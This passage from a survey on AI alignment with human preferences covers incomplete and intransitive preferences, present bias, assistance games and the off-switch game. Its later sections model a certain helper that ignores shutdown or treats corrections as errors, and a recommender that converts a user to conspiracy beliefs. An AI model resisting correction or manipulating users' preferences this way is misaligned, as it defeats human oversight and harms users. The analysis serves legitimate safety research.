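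Wang's argument is about agents that optimise for several objectives. The simplest method is to maximise a weighted sum of the objectives. A self-driving car's planner may score each possible path on safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and take the path with the best weighted total. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights are a considered moral judgment. Once the weights are fixed, any two options either tie or one scores better, so no choice is hard for the planner.

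The other method, *Pareto optimisation*, removes any option if another is better on at least one objective and no worse on the rest. Wang describes a study in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for allocating liver transplants. They identified the policies where, for example, reducing deaths further would make access less equal between regions, and left policymakers to choose among them.

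Many options can survive even when the choice is easy. If the objectives include eating cake, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake both survive, since each is better on one objective. Two options that a person likes equally can also both survive. The method therefore can't distinguish gaps from ties or obvious preferences. Wang finds a similar problem with measuring how evenly an agent spreads its probabilities over its actions, because a fifty-fifty split may come from a tie or a lack of information.

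Language models are a less clear case. They can describe a choice as hard and explain why, but Wang thinks they are predicting what a decision-maker would write, without weighing any objectives of their own. That view is contestable, since models now carry out long tasks, but the argument about optimisers doesn't depend on it.

As a remedy, Wang proposes a version of the set of utility functions, in which an agent would contain several reward models with slightly different weights and treat a choice as hard when they disagree. Wang has not tested the idea and expects it to be slower and more expensive. Each model would itself be an optimiser, which suggests that the obstacle is having a single ranking, not optimisation itself.

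An agent that recognises a hard choice still has to do something. Wang thinks a coin toss is fine for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but often inappropriate for a choice like the one Sartre's student faced. Handing the decision back to a person is a natural alternative, but a self-driving car that did this at every hard choice would be useless and probably dangerous.

### Preference data without preferences

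Gaps also affect the data that helpers learn from. Suppose someone books a trip to Lisbon. They may prefer it, they may have picked it arbitrarily, or they may have started without a preference and formed one by thinking it over. Wang points out that the booking looks the same in all three cases. An algorithm trained on it will record that Lisbon is better for this person, which is true in the first case and perhaps the third.

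Repeated choices help only partly. Suppose the person tosses a coin each time and picks each city half the time. A Boltzmann model then assigns the two equal value. If we add a free museum pass for Barcelona, worth 0.5 to this person, the model with $\beta = 1$ predicts that they will choose Barcelona 62 percent of the time. Someone with a gap may keep tossing the coin, and the failed prediction would show that they weren't indifferent. Wang holds that behaviour alone can't clearly distinguish gaps from equality or uncertainty. This seems too strong for equality, given enough choices of this kind, but right for uncertainty, since an unsure person might ignore the museum pass too.

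Researchers could add an "incommensurable" button to their surveys. Wang doubts that most respondents could use it reliably, because they would have to distinguish a gap from indifference and from uncertainty about their own preferences. Trained experts might manage, but a small panel of them wouldn't represent everyone else.

### Norms and values in place of preferences

If preferences have gaps, a helper needs something else to guide it in those cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with the norms of their role, which for a general-purpose assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. When somebody faces a hard choice, a good assistant helps them make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better, and remains neutral about the result. An assistant given a complete ranking of careers might instead steer people towards a particular career before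 they had formed a preference.

They argue that existing training already works partly this way. The people who rate a language model's answers mostly judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, so they are applying a standard rather than expressing what they want for themselves. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) repeats this point and adds that the training data stay fixed while users and the world change.

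Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept a single reward function for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries and planning travel, in which people readily trade one value against another. Wang's holiday suggests that even preferences about travel can have a gap, though perhaps one that matters little.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make a related proposal to give the helper a richer description of what people care about. They note that a preference for career over relationships looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. Their *thick models of value* would represent people's reasons and distinguish lasting values from passing tastes and addictions. An assistant with such a model might realise that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. They acknowledge that the approach is still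 mostly theoretical and has few implementations. Knowing someone's reasons might also let the helper explain why a choice is hard, but it wouldn't necessarily tell the helper how to weigh salary against interesting work.

Wang replies that the norms of a role can produce incommensurable options too. A careers adviser should be both candid and encouraging, and there may be no correct way to weigh one against the other when a client has modest talent and high hopes. Wang concludes that this blocks the proposal. The example shows that norms won't remove every gap, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can still say that the adviser should respond to the client's own gap between law and philosophy by informing the client and leaving the choice to them. The conflict between candour and encouragement affects how the adviser talks to the client, but doesn't give the adviser a reason to choose the career.

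## Preferences that conflict or change

If a client ranks neither of two careers above the other, a helper can leave the decision to them. Other people state a preference that changes with how the question is worded, what other options are available, or when they are asked. A helper that follows one of their stated preferences therefore goes against another.

### Choices that run in a circle

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to produce conflicting preferences using five gambles, each with one prize and a fixed probability of winning it.

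| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave a gamble's prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. The discs for neighbouring gambles looked much alike, so Tversky expected some people to ignore them and take the bigger prize, choosing a over b, b over c and so on. The difference in chances between a and e was obvious, so he expected the same people to choose e over a.

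He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, and in each session they played one of their chosen gambles for money. The first participant chose a over b 75 percent of the time, b over c 85 percent, c over d 80 percent and d over e 85 percent. But they also chose e over a 85 percent of the time.

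People waver, so Tversky counted x as preferred to y only if the person chose it more than half the time. With $P(x,y)$ as the probability of choosing x over y, transitivity then requires

$$P(x,y) > \tfrac{1}{2} \text{ and } P(y,z) > \tfrac{1}{2} \;\Rightarrow\; P(x,z) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Six of the eight participants broke this rule, five of them by a statistically significant margin. A Boltzmann-rational person's choice probabilities never break it, whatever the value of $\beta$, because that person is more likely to choose the higher-valued option and the ordering of values is transitive. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants afterwards, they were almost certain that their own preferences were transitive.

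The effect depends heavily on the options. Among 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with these gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the steps in probability.

Later researchers found the pattern again several times but disagreed about what it proves. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne corrected an error in Tversky's statistics and found a significant violation in only one of the eight participants. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argued that unambiguous evidence was still lacking. A person may have several transitive rankings and switch between them. Suppose someone ranks three options a-b-c, b-c-a or c-a-b, from best to worst, depending on their mood, and the three moods are equally common. They will choose a over b, b over c, and c over a two-thirds of the time each, although every one of their rankings is transitive.

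Switching of this kind must satisfy a different condition, $P(a,b) + P(b,c) - P(a,c) \le 1$, and the same limit applies to any other three options. Tversky's first participant exceeds it for a, c and e, where the sum is $0.70 + 0.60 - 0.15 = 1.15$, though with only 20 choices per pair, the excess could be due to chance.

In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reanalysed data from 116 participants in Tversky's study and four replications. For 35 percent, the evidence strongly favoured a model that breaks Tversky's rule. For 23 percent, it favoured a model that also breaks the condition for switching between rankings. These shares are probably on the low side, because the 116 include 26 people whom the original researchers screened out and never tested further.

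A substantial minority of people choose in circles, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, when the gambles are likely to produce this pattern. Tversky's explanation, that people ignore small differences, has less support. Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices fit such a rule, and Ranyard and colleagues got a better fit from a model in which people weigh the difference in chances against the difference in prizes. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) found that circular choices could even be the most common pattern with lotteries designed to produce them.

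Consistent choices don't prove a considered preference. *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2020), a review, found that many transitive patterns matched a rule based on only one feature. For example, a person can choose consistently by always taking the bigger prize, without ever weighing the risk.

### One question asked in two ways

In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 261 male undergraduates pairs of bets in which one bet had the better chance of winning and the other had the bigger prize. A 90 percent chance of $4 and a 30 percent chance of $12 would make such a pair. The students first chose between the bets and later priced each one separately. Many chose the safer bet and then priced the riskier one higher. In the first of three experiments, 127 of 173 participants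 priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversal to how people price bets. People start from the prize and adjust downwards for the bet's other features. Someone who starts at $12 and stops at $5 has priced the risky bet above the most the safe one can pay. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so the size of the prize matters less.

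This finding has replicated well. Lichtenstein and Slovic found it again among casino customers (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972). According to Collins and James (2015), it persisted when the economists Grether and Plott changed the method in 1979, though Cox and Grether made reversals less frequent in 1996. López-Pérez and Spiegelman found that helping people compare the bets while they set prices did not reduce reversals (*Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*, 2024). A helper would get such a person the safer bet if it learned from their choices, but the riskier one if it learned from their prices.

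In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) found that rewording a choice reversed which option most students preferred. They asked students to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When 152 students read that a programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When another 155 read that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22 percent preferred it to a one-in-three chance that nobody would die.

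Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment in 36 samples and found the same effect at roughly half the original size. Each person saw only one version, so the experiment doesn't show that any individual contradicted themselves. Some readers may also have taken "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200. But a helper that asks about someone's attitude to risk has to choose a wording, and the wording affects the answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude from research of this kind that asking about a preference influences how it forms.

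### A plan to save

A person's choices can also conflict when the question stays the same and only time passes. In March, someone decides whether to save £100 of April's pay. Spending it would give them 100 units of enjoyment in April, and saving it would give them 120 units in May. The person is *present-biased*, meaning that they give extra weight to whatever is happening now. Economists often use a form that Laibson popularised in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997):

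$$U_t = u_t + b \sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^k u_{t+k}$$

Here $u_t$ is the enjoyment in month $t$, $\gamma$ is the ordinary discount factor, and $b$ is a further reduction that applies equally to all future months. Let $b = 0.7$ and, to simplify the arithmetic, $\gamma = 1$.

| Date of decision | Value of spending in April | Value of saving until May | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.7 × 100 = 70 | 0.7 × 120 = 84 | Save |
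| April | 100 | 0.7 × 120 = 84 | Spend |

The person has learned nothing new between the two dates. In March both rewards are in the future, so $b$ reduces their values by the same proportion and the person prefers the larger one. By April the spending is in the present, and $b$ no longer reduces its value. Someone with $b = 1$ would keep to the plan for any value of $\gamma$, because waiting a month changes both values by the same factor.

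A helper that assumes one fixed reward function can't fit both decisions. If it observes as many plans as lapses, it will conclude that the person is nearly indifferent between saving and spending, although they have a clear preference on each date. If it also has access to the bank account, it must decide whether to release the money in April.

### Which choice counts

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, answer by looking for choices that never conflict. Let $X$ be the set of available options, $d$ the conditions of choice, such as the date or the wording, and $C(X,d)$ what the person chooses. Then x is better than y if

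$$y \notin C(X,d) \text{ for every } d \text{ and every } X \text{ that contains both x and y}$$

x counts as better than y only if the person never takes y when x is available. This rule removes circular preferences. Someone who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a must still take something when all three are on offer. If they take b, a no longer counts as better than b.

The rule doesn't rank saving and spending in the example, because the person chooses saving in March and spending in April. In March the person would save for any return on the savings above 100 units, but in April only for one above $100/0.7 \approx 143$. The helper can therefore treat saving as better when the return is above 143 and spending as better when it is below 100. Between those values the rule gives no guidance, so the helper is in the same position as one facing a gap.

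Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst discard a choice if there is evidence that the person misperceived the situation. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks left and steps in front of a car coming from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that the visitor wanted to be hit. But the April spender knows exactly what the money will buy and what the savings would be worth, so that choice is hard to discard on the same grounds.

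Many behavioural economists go further and try to work out what the person would choose if they made no errors, including lapses of self-control. Critics call this *preference purification*. In the example, the obvious candidate for an error is present bias. Removing it by setting $b = 1$ leaves 120 against 100, so the helper should keep the money in the account.

That answer is definite, and many savers would probably want it, but it assumes that April's weighting is the mistake. One could equally say that people planning a month ahead are too detached to appreciate what they will be giving up. The choices fit both descriptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead one to expect. Framing effects are even harder to remove from preferences, since nobody has shown whether "200 saved" or "400 die" brings out a person's true attitude to risk.

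In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that purification presupposes a consistent chooser inside each person, whose preferences psychology merely distorts. They think there is no evidence for such a chooser. For example, a customer might take cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter and fruit when it isn't. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, the customer might still find the cake more appealing when it is at the front. This needn't involve any error of reasoning, so correcting errors may leave the customer's choices as inconsistent as before.

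A defender of purification can accept this about cake and still hold that saving is different, because people who fail to save often complain about it themselves. Infante and colleagues' argument is strongest when the person sees nothing wrong with either choice.

In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), Sugden had already proposed a standard that doesn't need consistent preferences, and he developed it in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). The standard judges a person's situation by what they can choose. A set of options that contains everything in another set, plus at least one more, offers more opportunity, whatever the person picks. Sugden's reason is that people can regard all their actions over time as their own, without having to explain why they changed their minds.

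Under this standard, the helper should open a savings account if the person lacks one, and leave the money available in April. If they spend it, they have used an opportunity. The person who made the plan in March may find this unhelpful, since they wanted to be kept from spending the money in April. People sometimes pay for devices that bind them, and a helper that only adds options can't replace those devices. Comparing sets of options by inclusion also leaves many sets unranked, such as an account that pays 5 percent but forbids withdrawals and one that pays 2 percent and allows them. Technical measures of opportunity rank such cases by assigning each set a number.

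### When the helper changes the preference

The saver's helper had to choose between two existing preferences, but it might also change one of them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes a user, Alice, who asks an assistant to refuse any future orders for unhealthy food, and later asks it for fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction could learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up eating badly and feeling content, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

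To analyse such cases, the paper extends the Markov decision process. A *dynamic reward Markov decision process* adds a variable $\theta$ for the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the helper's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the outside world. The designer then has to decide whose rewards to add up. Over $H$ steps, two possible totals are

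$$U_{\text{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \qquad U_{\text{IR}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The real-time reward, $U_{\text{RT}}$, scores each step by the person's state at that step, while the initial reward, $U_{\text{IR}}$, scores every step by the person's initial state.

In the paper's main example, a system can show a user named Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. Bob rates being shown one at −100 at first, but at +100 once he believes. If doing nothing is worth 0, showing him conspiracy theories for ten steps gives a real-time total of $-100 + 9 \times 100 = 800$, so the best policy for $U_{\text{RT}}$ is to convert him. The best policy for $U_{\text{IR}}$ is to leave him alone. The paper argues that recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to the real-time version, since each click reflects what the user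 wants at that moment.

Scoring by the initial reward isn't safe either. If Bob already believes the theories when the system meets him, the best policy for $U_{\text{IR}}$ is to keep showing them to him forever. A therapy chatbot that learned a patient's preferences at the start might likewise encourage unhealthy habits of thought that he would otherwise have come to question. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he had it. His initial reward favours pushing him into poetry, which he would regret under his later reward.

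The paper calls a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Making $\theta$ part of the state doesn't remove the ambiguity, because somebody must still choose which reward function to apply, and the mathematics doesn't determine that choice. Bob's numbers would be the same if the story were about something he had good reason to learn to like, but most people would then approve of the influence. Comparing −100 for one Bob with +100 for the other also requires both numbers to be on the same scale, which is as hard to establish as it is between two different people.

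The paper compares eight ways of defining the right objective. Each either rewards some influence that people would object to or is so cautious that the helper should do nothing in many situations. One of the cautious ones accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under every reward function. Like Bernheim and Rangel's rule, it requires unanimity, in this case among the people someone might become. Kanwal and Tran point out that inaction always passes this test, so a helper could satisfy it by never helping. The paper's conclusion is mildly hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, in ways that most of them find acceptable, without a theory of what is optimal.

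### Steering an algorithm despite one's lapses

Users can also influence the system. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models a user as having a deliberate part, which decides whether to open an item, and an impulsive part, which decides how long to stay. The algorithm recommends whatever it predicts will keep the user longest. Someone who wants calm music for work may stay much longer with a favourite singer who distracts them, which leads the algorithm to recommend the singer.

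The user can correct the algorithm by refusing its recommendations of the singer. Suppose the singer keeps them listening for 30 minutes on average and calm music for 10. If they always accept calm music, it becomes the better recommendation for the algorithm only when they accept the singer less than a third of the time. Each time they refuse, they miss whatever enjoyment the singer would have given them.

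Refusing is worthwhile only if the user looks far enough ahead. Suppose each recommendation of the singer is worth 1 to the user, each recommendation of calm music is worth 2, and three refusals make the algorithm switch for good. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, refusing is worth $2\gamma^3/(1-\gamma)$ and giving in is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, so refusing is better only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.79. Shirali proves that such a threshold exists in the full model, where the algorithm is also learning from other users who really want the singer. Users below the threshold end up serving the algorithm's objective. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that brings no benefit, can lower the threshold considerably, because the user can express disinterest without giving up the item.

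The results are mathematical and assume that the deliberate part of the user knows the user's true interests. This part resembles the inner rational agent that Infante and colleagues describe. The model also keeps those interests fixed throughout a session, so it leaves out influence that changes them, as in Bob's case.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran assume that a helper can't avoid influencing a person's preferences, and propose limits on how it may do so. They describe these preferences as layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. The helper would try to improve the person's estimated wellbeing, using only policies that respect certain constraints.

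One constraint caps the accumulated disagreement between the layers. Another requires that the person, looking back at the end of some period, wouldn't prefer a readily available alternative. The length of the period matters a lot, because the saver might be happy with the decision on the evening they spend the £100 but wish by May that they had kept the money.

Looking back is no protection if the helper has changed the person who does the looking, since the converted Bob would approve of his conversion. Kanwal and Tran therefore also limit the change itself. Let $\pi$ be the helper's policy and $\pi_0$ a baseline for comparison. The requirement is

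$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le B$$

where $d$ measures how far the person's expected preferences under the helper have moved from what they would have been under the baseline, and $B$ is the total the designer permits. There is a separate limit on the change at any one step. A further constraint forbids the helper to make the person's factual errors worse, so it couldn't make the saver content to spend by telling them falsely that the account pays nothing.

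All of this is a sketch, with no experiments. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure $d$, how large $B$ should be and what baseline to use. For many uses the baseline might be no intervention, but they acknowledge that this is inadequate for someone with an addiction, whose preferences without help may be the problem. For teaching, they suggest a human tutor as the baseline.

Their last constraint applies when the helper's estimate of what someone wants is uncertain, conflicted or unstable. The helper should then rely less on the estimate and do more to preserve the person's future options. With the £100, that could mean keeping the money within reach in April, even though in March the person had hoped it would be out of reach.

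## Inferring the goal while helping

A helper that is unsure what someone wants can act cautiously or improve its estimate of their goal as they act. The standard model of the second approach is the *assistance game*. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a Markov game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function.

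In the game, the human and the robot share a reward function so that the robot always aims to get the human what the human wants. Learning changes only the robot's beliefs about what that is. If the robot instead watched people in the morning and adopted their reward function as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself.

### The parts of the game

Suppose a recipient carrying a heavy box stands midway between two doors, A on the left and B on the right. The helper has time to open only one.

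| Element | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{S}$ | Possible states of the world | Where the recipient is and which door is open |
| $\mathcal{A}^H$, $\mathcal{A}^R$ | Actions of the recipient and of the helper | Step left or right; wait, open A or open B |
| $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ | Probability of the next state, given both actions | Every action succeeds |
| $\Theta$ | Possible goals | Get through A, get through B |
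| $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ | Reward that both players receive if the goal is $\theta$ | 1 for opening the right door, −4 for the wrong one |
| $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ | Initial probabilities of states and goals | Each goal has probability 0.5 |
| $\gamma$ | Discount factor | 1, to keep the arithmetic simple |

The goal $\theta$ stays the same throughout the game. The recipient knows it from the start, but the helper never observes it. Both know $P_0$, so the recipient knows the probability the helper initially assigns to each goal.

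In the original version, both players choose their actions at the same time and then see what the other did. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the paper with the block-building robot, the person moves first in each round, and the example follows that order.

### One round, step by step

The recipient is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$, and a step towards the door they want is worth 1 more to them than a step away from it. They therefore step towards it with probability 0.73 and away from it with probability 0.27. Suppose they step left.

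The helper then updates its beliefs. Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier probability of each goal by the probability of the observed step under that goal, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$P(A \mid \text{left}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.73}{0.5 \times 0.73 + 0.5 \times 0.27} = 0.73$$

If the recipient takes a second step left in the next round, the same calculation raises the probability of A to 0.88.

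Finally, the helper decides whether to open door A or wait. Let $p$ be the probability of A. Opening the door is worth $p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4$ on average and waiting is worth 0, so opening is better than waiting only if $p$ is above 0.8. The average value of opening is about −0.35 after one step and 0.40 after two, so the helper should wait after the first step and open the door after the second.

This assumes help is useless from the third step on. After the first step, the helper expects the second step to go left with probability 0.61. Waiting is therefore worth about 0.25, because the helper may still be able to help, with better information. If the second step goes right, the two steps cancel out as evidence and the helper leaves both doors shut.

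When to help depends on how much is lost by waiting as well as on how sure the helper is. Without the deadline, the helper would do better to wait for a third step than to act after two, and to open door A only if the third step also went left. This strategy would be worth 0.52 on average.

It also depends on the model of the recipient. If their real $\beta$ were 0.3, two steps left would justify a probability of only 0.65, and opening door A would lose 0.77 on average.

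Planning of this kind is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a decision problem in which part of the state, here the goal, is hidden. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is always a best plan that depends only on the visible state and the helper's current probabilities, so the helper doesn't need to store the history that produced them. For example, a recipient who steps left, right and left again leaves the helper with the same probability, 0.73, as one who steps left once.

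### Learning first and helping afterwards

In inverse reinforcement learning, the program usually stops collecting evidence about the goal before it starts to optimise. If learning ended after the recipient's first step, the helper would never see the second step and could do no better than leave both doors shut.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that once learning has stopped, the best policy maximises the average of the reward functions the helper still considers possible. The helper then has no reason to wait for more evidence or check with anyone.

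Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them, but someone who expects help afterwards has a reason to teach. A model by Fern and colleagues (2014) also includes a hidden goal, but it leaves out this incentive because it treats the person as part of the environment.

In an example from the 2016 paper, a person first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1 - \theta$, and the robot initially considers every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples.

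| Person makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

A person working alone would do better to make two staples, but the robot takes that choice as a sign of a clear preference. By making one of each instead, the person gives up 0.02 but gains about 4 overall. In the best joint solution, people make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas a person working alone would do so only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

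Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also measured the value of teaching in a simulation with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. A program playing the human steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then continued alone from a random position. When the program was set to collect as much reward as it could, it went straight to the best spot and stayed there, but when it was set to teach, it visited other good areas too. The robot came significantly closer to the best achievable reward after the teaching demonstrations. Because a program played the human, the experiment doesn't show whether people teach this way.

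### Why an uncertain helper accepts correction

In 2017 the same researchers used a small assistance game to ask whether a robot would let a person switch it off. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) restate this *off-switch game* in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* and prove its results again for a helper that learns from people's stated preferences. The helper can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then either allows the action or switches the helper off.

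Let $u$ be the value of the proposed action to the person, and let doing nothing be worth 0. A person who always decides correctly allows the action exactly when $u$ is positive. Deferring is then worth $\max(u, 0)$, and on average

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[u], 0)$$

The right-hand side is the value of the better option between acting at once and doing nothing, so the helper never loses by deferring. After two steps towards door A, opening it at once is worth 0.40. Proposing to open it is worth 0.88, because the recipient agrees if A is right and stops the helper if it isn't. The helper accepts the off switch because the recipient knows which door is right and the helper doesn't.

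### How that reason fades

Once the helper is more than 80 percent sure of A, deferring is worth $4(1-p)$ more than acting at once. The difference is 0.48 when $p$ is 0.88, 0.04 when it is 0.99, and zero when the helper is certain. If consulting the recipient carries a penalty of 0.05 for time and annoyance, the 99-percent-sure helper will act alone. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when communication carries a penalty, a helper with no uncertainty never defers, even to a person who makes no mistakes.

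People make mistakes, which further weakens the helper's reason to defer. If the recipient gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability, a helper at $p = 0.88$ should still defer as long as that probability is no more than 35 percent. At $p = 0.99$ the limit is just under 4 percent, and a helper that is certain should not defer to anyone who is ever wrong. Benavoli and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, and still find that a helper that is certain never defers to a fallible person.

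They also simulated 1,000 sets of preferences, giving the helper 30 noisy comparisons from each. A helper that kept only its best estimate never deferred. Helpers that tracked their uncertainty, using one of three approximate methods, sometimes deferred, and the choice of method made little difference.

A confident helper that ignores correction does no harm if its confidence is justified. But a helper can also be confident because its prior excludes the truth, as with the kitchen helper that never considered a hot-water bottle. Suppose the corridor is longer and the recipient is heading for a lift beyond door A, but the lift isn't on the helper's list of possible goals. After the recipient takes ten steps to the left, the helper is 99.995 percent sure the goal is door A. If the recipient now stops it from opening door A, and the helper thinks the recipient errs 1 percent of the time, it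 will treat the correction as a mistake and remain more than 99 percent sure of A.

The guarantee can also fail when the recipient and the helper disagree about the facts, a criticism that Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge and attribute to Garber and colleagues. For example, a helper that knows door B is blocked may think the recipient refused door A because of a mistake about the building, and so discount the refusal.

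Benavoli and colleagues propose a shutdown rule that doesn't depend on uncertainty. The helper compares outcomes first by whether it obeyed the shutdown instruction, and considers the task only if they are equal on that. A large fixed bonus for obeying wouldn't be enough. If the bonus were 100 and each task were worth 1, a helper with more than 100 tasks left would do better by staying on.

Giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority means the helper obeys it however confident it is, but designers have to build that priority in because it no longer follows from the wish to help. Absolute priority also suits only clear instructions. Applied to "do not kill", it might prevent a robot from driving at all, since every journey carries some risk of killing someone.

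### Reading actions as signals

A person may be unable to correct a helper even when the helper's list of possible goals includes the true one. In the block-building game of *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each place one more. A wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants the wide shape, but the robot gives that goal a probability of only 0.2.

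The person places a block at the side. A robot that assumes people act as if they were alone expects someone building the wide shape to do this every time, and someone building the tall shape to do it half the time, since the order of the two blocks doesn't matter. The probability of the wide shape therefore rises only to 0.33, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. The person had no better move, because a block on top would have ruled out the wide shape. The robot makes the same mistake whenever the initial probability of the wide shape is below one third, however rational it assumes the person to be.

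The paper's solution, from July 2026, combines *pedagogic* action by the person, chosen to inform the robot, with *pragmatic* interpretation by the robot. The robot imagines a person who predicts how a robot like the first one, but slightly erratic, will respond to each move. If that person wants the tall shape, a block on top removes all doubt and usually gets the right response, whereas a block at the side leaves some doubt. With the imagined robot's $\beta$ at 1, the block on top is worth 1.76 and the block at the side is worth 1.32. Such a person would therefore start the tall shape on top, so the real robot concludes that a block at the side must mean the wide shape and places its own block at the side.

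One round of this reasoning solves the whole game optimally if every goal has its own distinguishing action and signalling doesn't slow the task. It takes little computation, and the amount grows in proportion to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions. The paper leaves open what to do when one action is the best signal for several goals.

The solution also depends on people signalling in the way the robot expects. Suppose the initial probabilities are accurate, so that 80 percent of people want the tall shape. If everyone signals, the pragmatic robot is always right and the literal one is right 80 percent of the time. If nobody thinks about the robot, half of those who want the tall shape start at the side, and the pragmatic robot builds the wrong shape for them. Its success rate falls to 60 percent, while the literal robot's stays at 80 percent.

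The paper's answer to this kind of worry is that the pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, which gives them more control over the result. This is a good answer if people can learn the convention after a failure or two. The paper doesn't show whether they can, because it tests the method by calculation on the block example, without human participants.

### Larger games

Most assistance games are much harder to solve. The method in the 2016 paper plans for both players together, and at each step it has to choose a rule for what the person would do under every possible goal. With five actions and ten goals, there are $5^{10}$ such rules, or nearly ten million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the person has full information. Its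 method also doesn't require the person to be perfectly rational. In the larger problems it could solve, the human player taught and the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching.

Earlier studies used small grids, simple tasks such as collecting lemons or gemstones, and around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. No program could store a separate probability for each, so the goals need some structure. For example, if a goal has 400 parts with ten options each, there are $10^{400}$ combinations, but a helper that treats the parts as independent needs only 4,000 probabilities.

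*AssistanceZero* builds on techniques for solving large games, modelling human behaviour and training collaborative agents. Even a large space of possible goals may leave out what a person wants if no combination of its parts expresses it.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, also from July 2026) considers that method and the 2018 one effective in practice, but notes that neither provably plays optimally. It proves guarantees for a simpler game that repeats over $T$ rounds. In each round the person has a preference, which may differ from the previous one, and acts on it. The helper sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then see a reward between 0 and 1. They start without a common language, so they have to learn what each action signals.

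The paper measures success by *assistance regret*:

$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)})$$

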